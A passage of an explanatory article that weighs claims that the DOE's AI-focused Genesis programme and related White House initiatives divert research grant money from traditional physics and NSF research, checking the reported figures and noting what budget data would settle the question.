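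Griffin's figure is doubtful. Ten percent would be $840 million, but the call was for $294 million, or 3.5%. Adding the entire December round raises the share to about 7%, and part of that round came from the 2025 law. Granted's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* also suggests another cause for the shortage of grants, the rising cost of running laboratories and instruments. It reports that operations take up more than half of the $866 million nuclear physics budget. If those costs rise while the total stays the same, less money is left for grants even without Genesis.

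The National Science Foundation (NSF), a separate agency, faces a similar accusation. A *Nature* article alleged that about $1.5 billion of NSF money was going to White House initiatives such as Genesis. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reports that members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, about the article. Kratsios referred questions about the allocation to NSF.

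In an interview with Zhang published on 20 November 2026, Gil rejected reports that DOE's science office was diverting research funds. A complete denial is difficult because DOE, by its own description of the call, pays for the projects from existing funds. If the total budget stays the same, a dollar spent on a Genesis award cannot go to an ordinary grant.

But some of that money goes back to the same fields. The October awards include an MIT project on the theory of the force that binds quarks and a Berkeley Lab project on particle accelerators. A physicist who can use AI may lose one source of funding and gain another, while a colleague whose experiment has no use for AI has less money to compete for. DOE would have to publish each programme's research grants from before and after Genesis, along with the Genesis awards in the same field, to show how much each field has lost.
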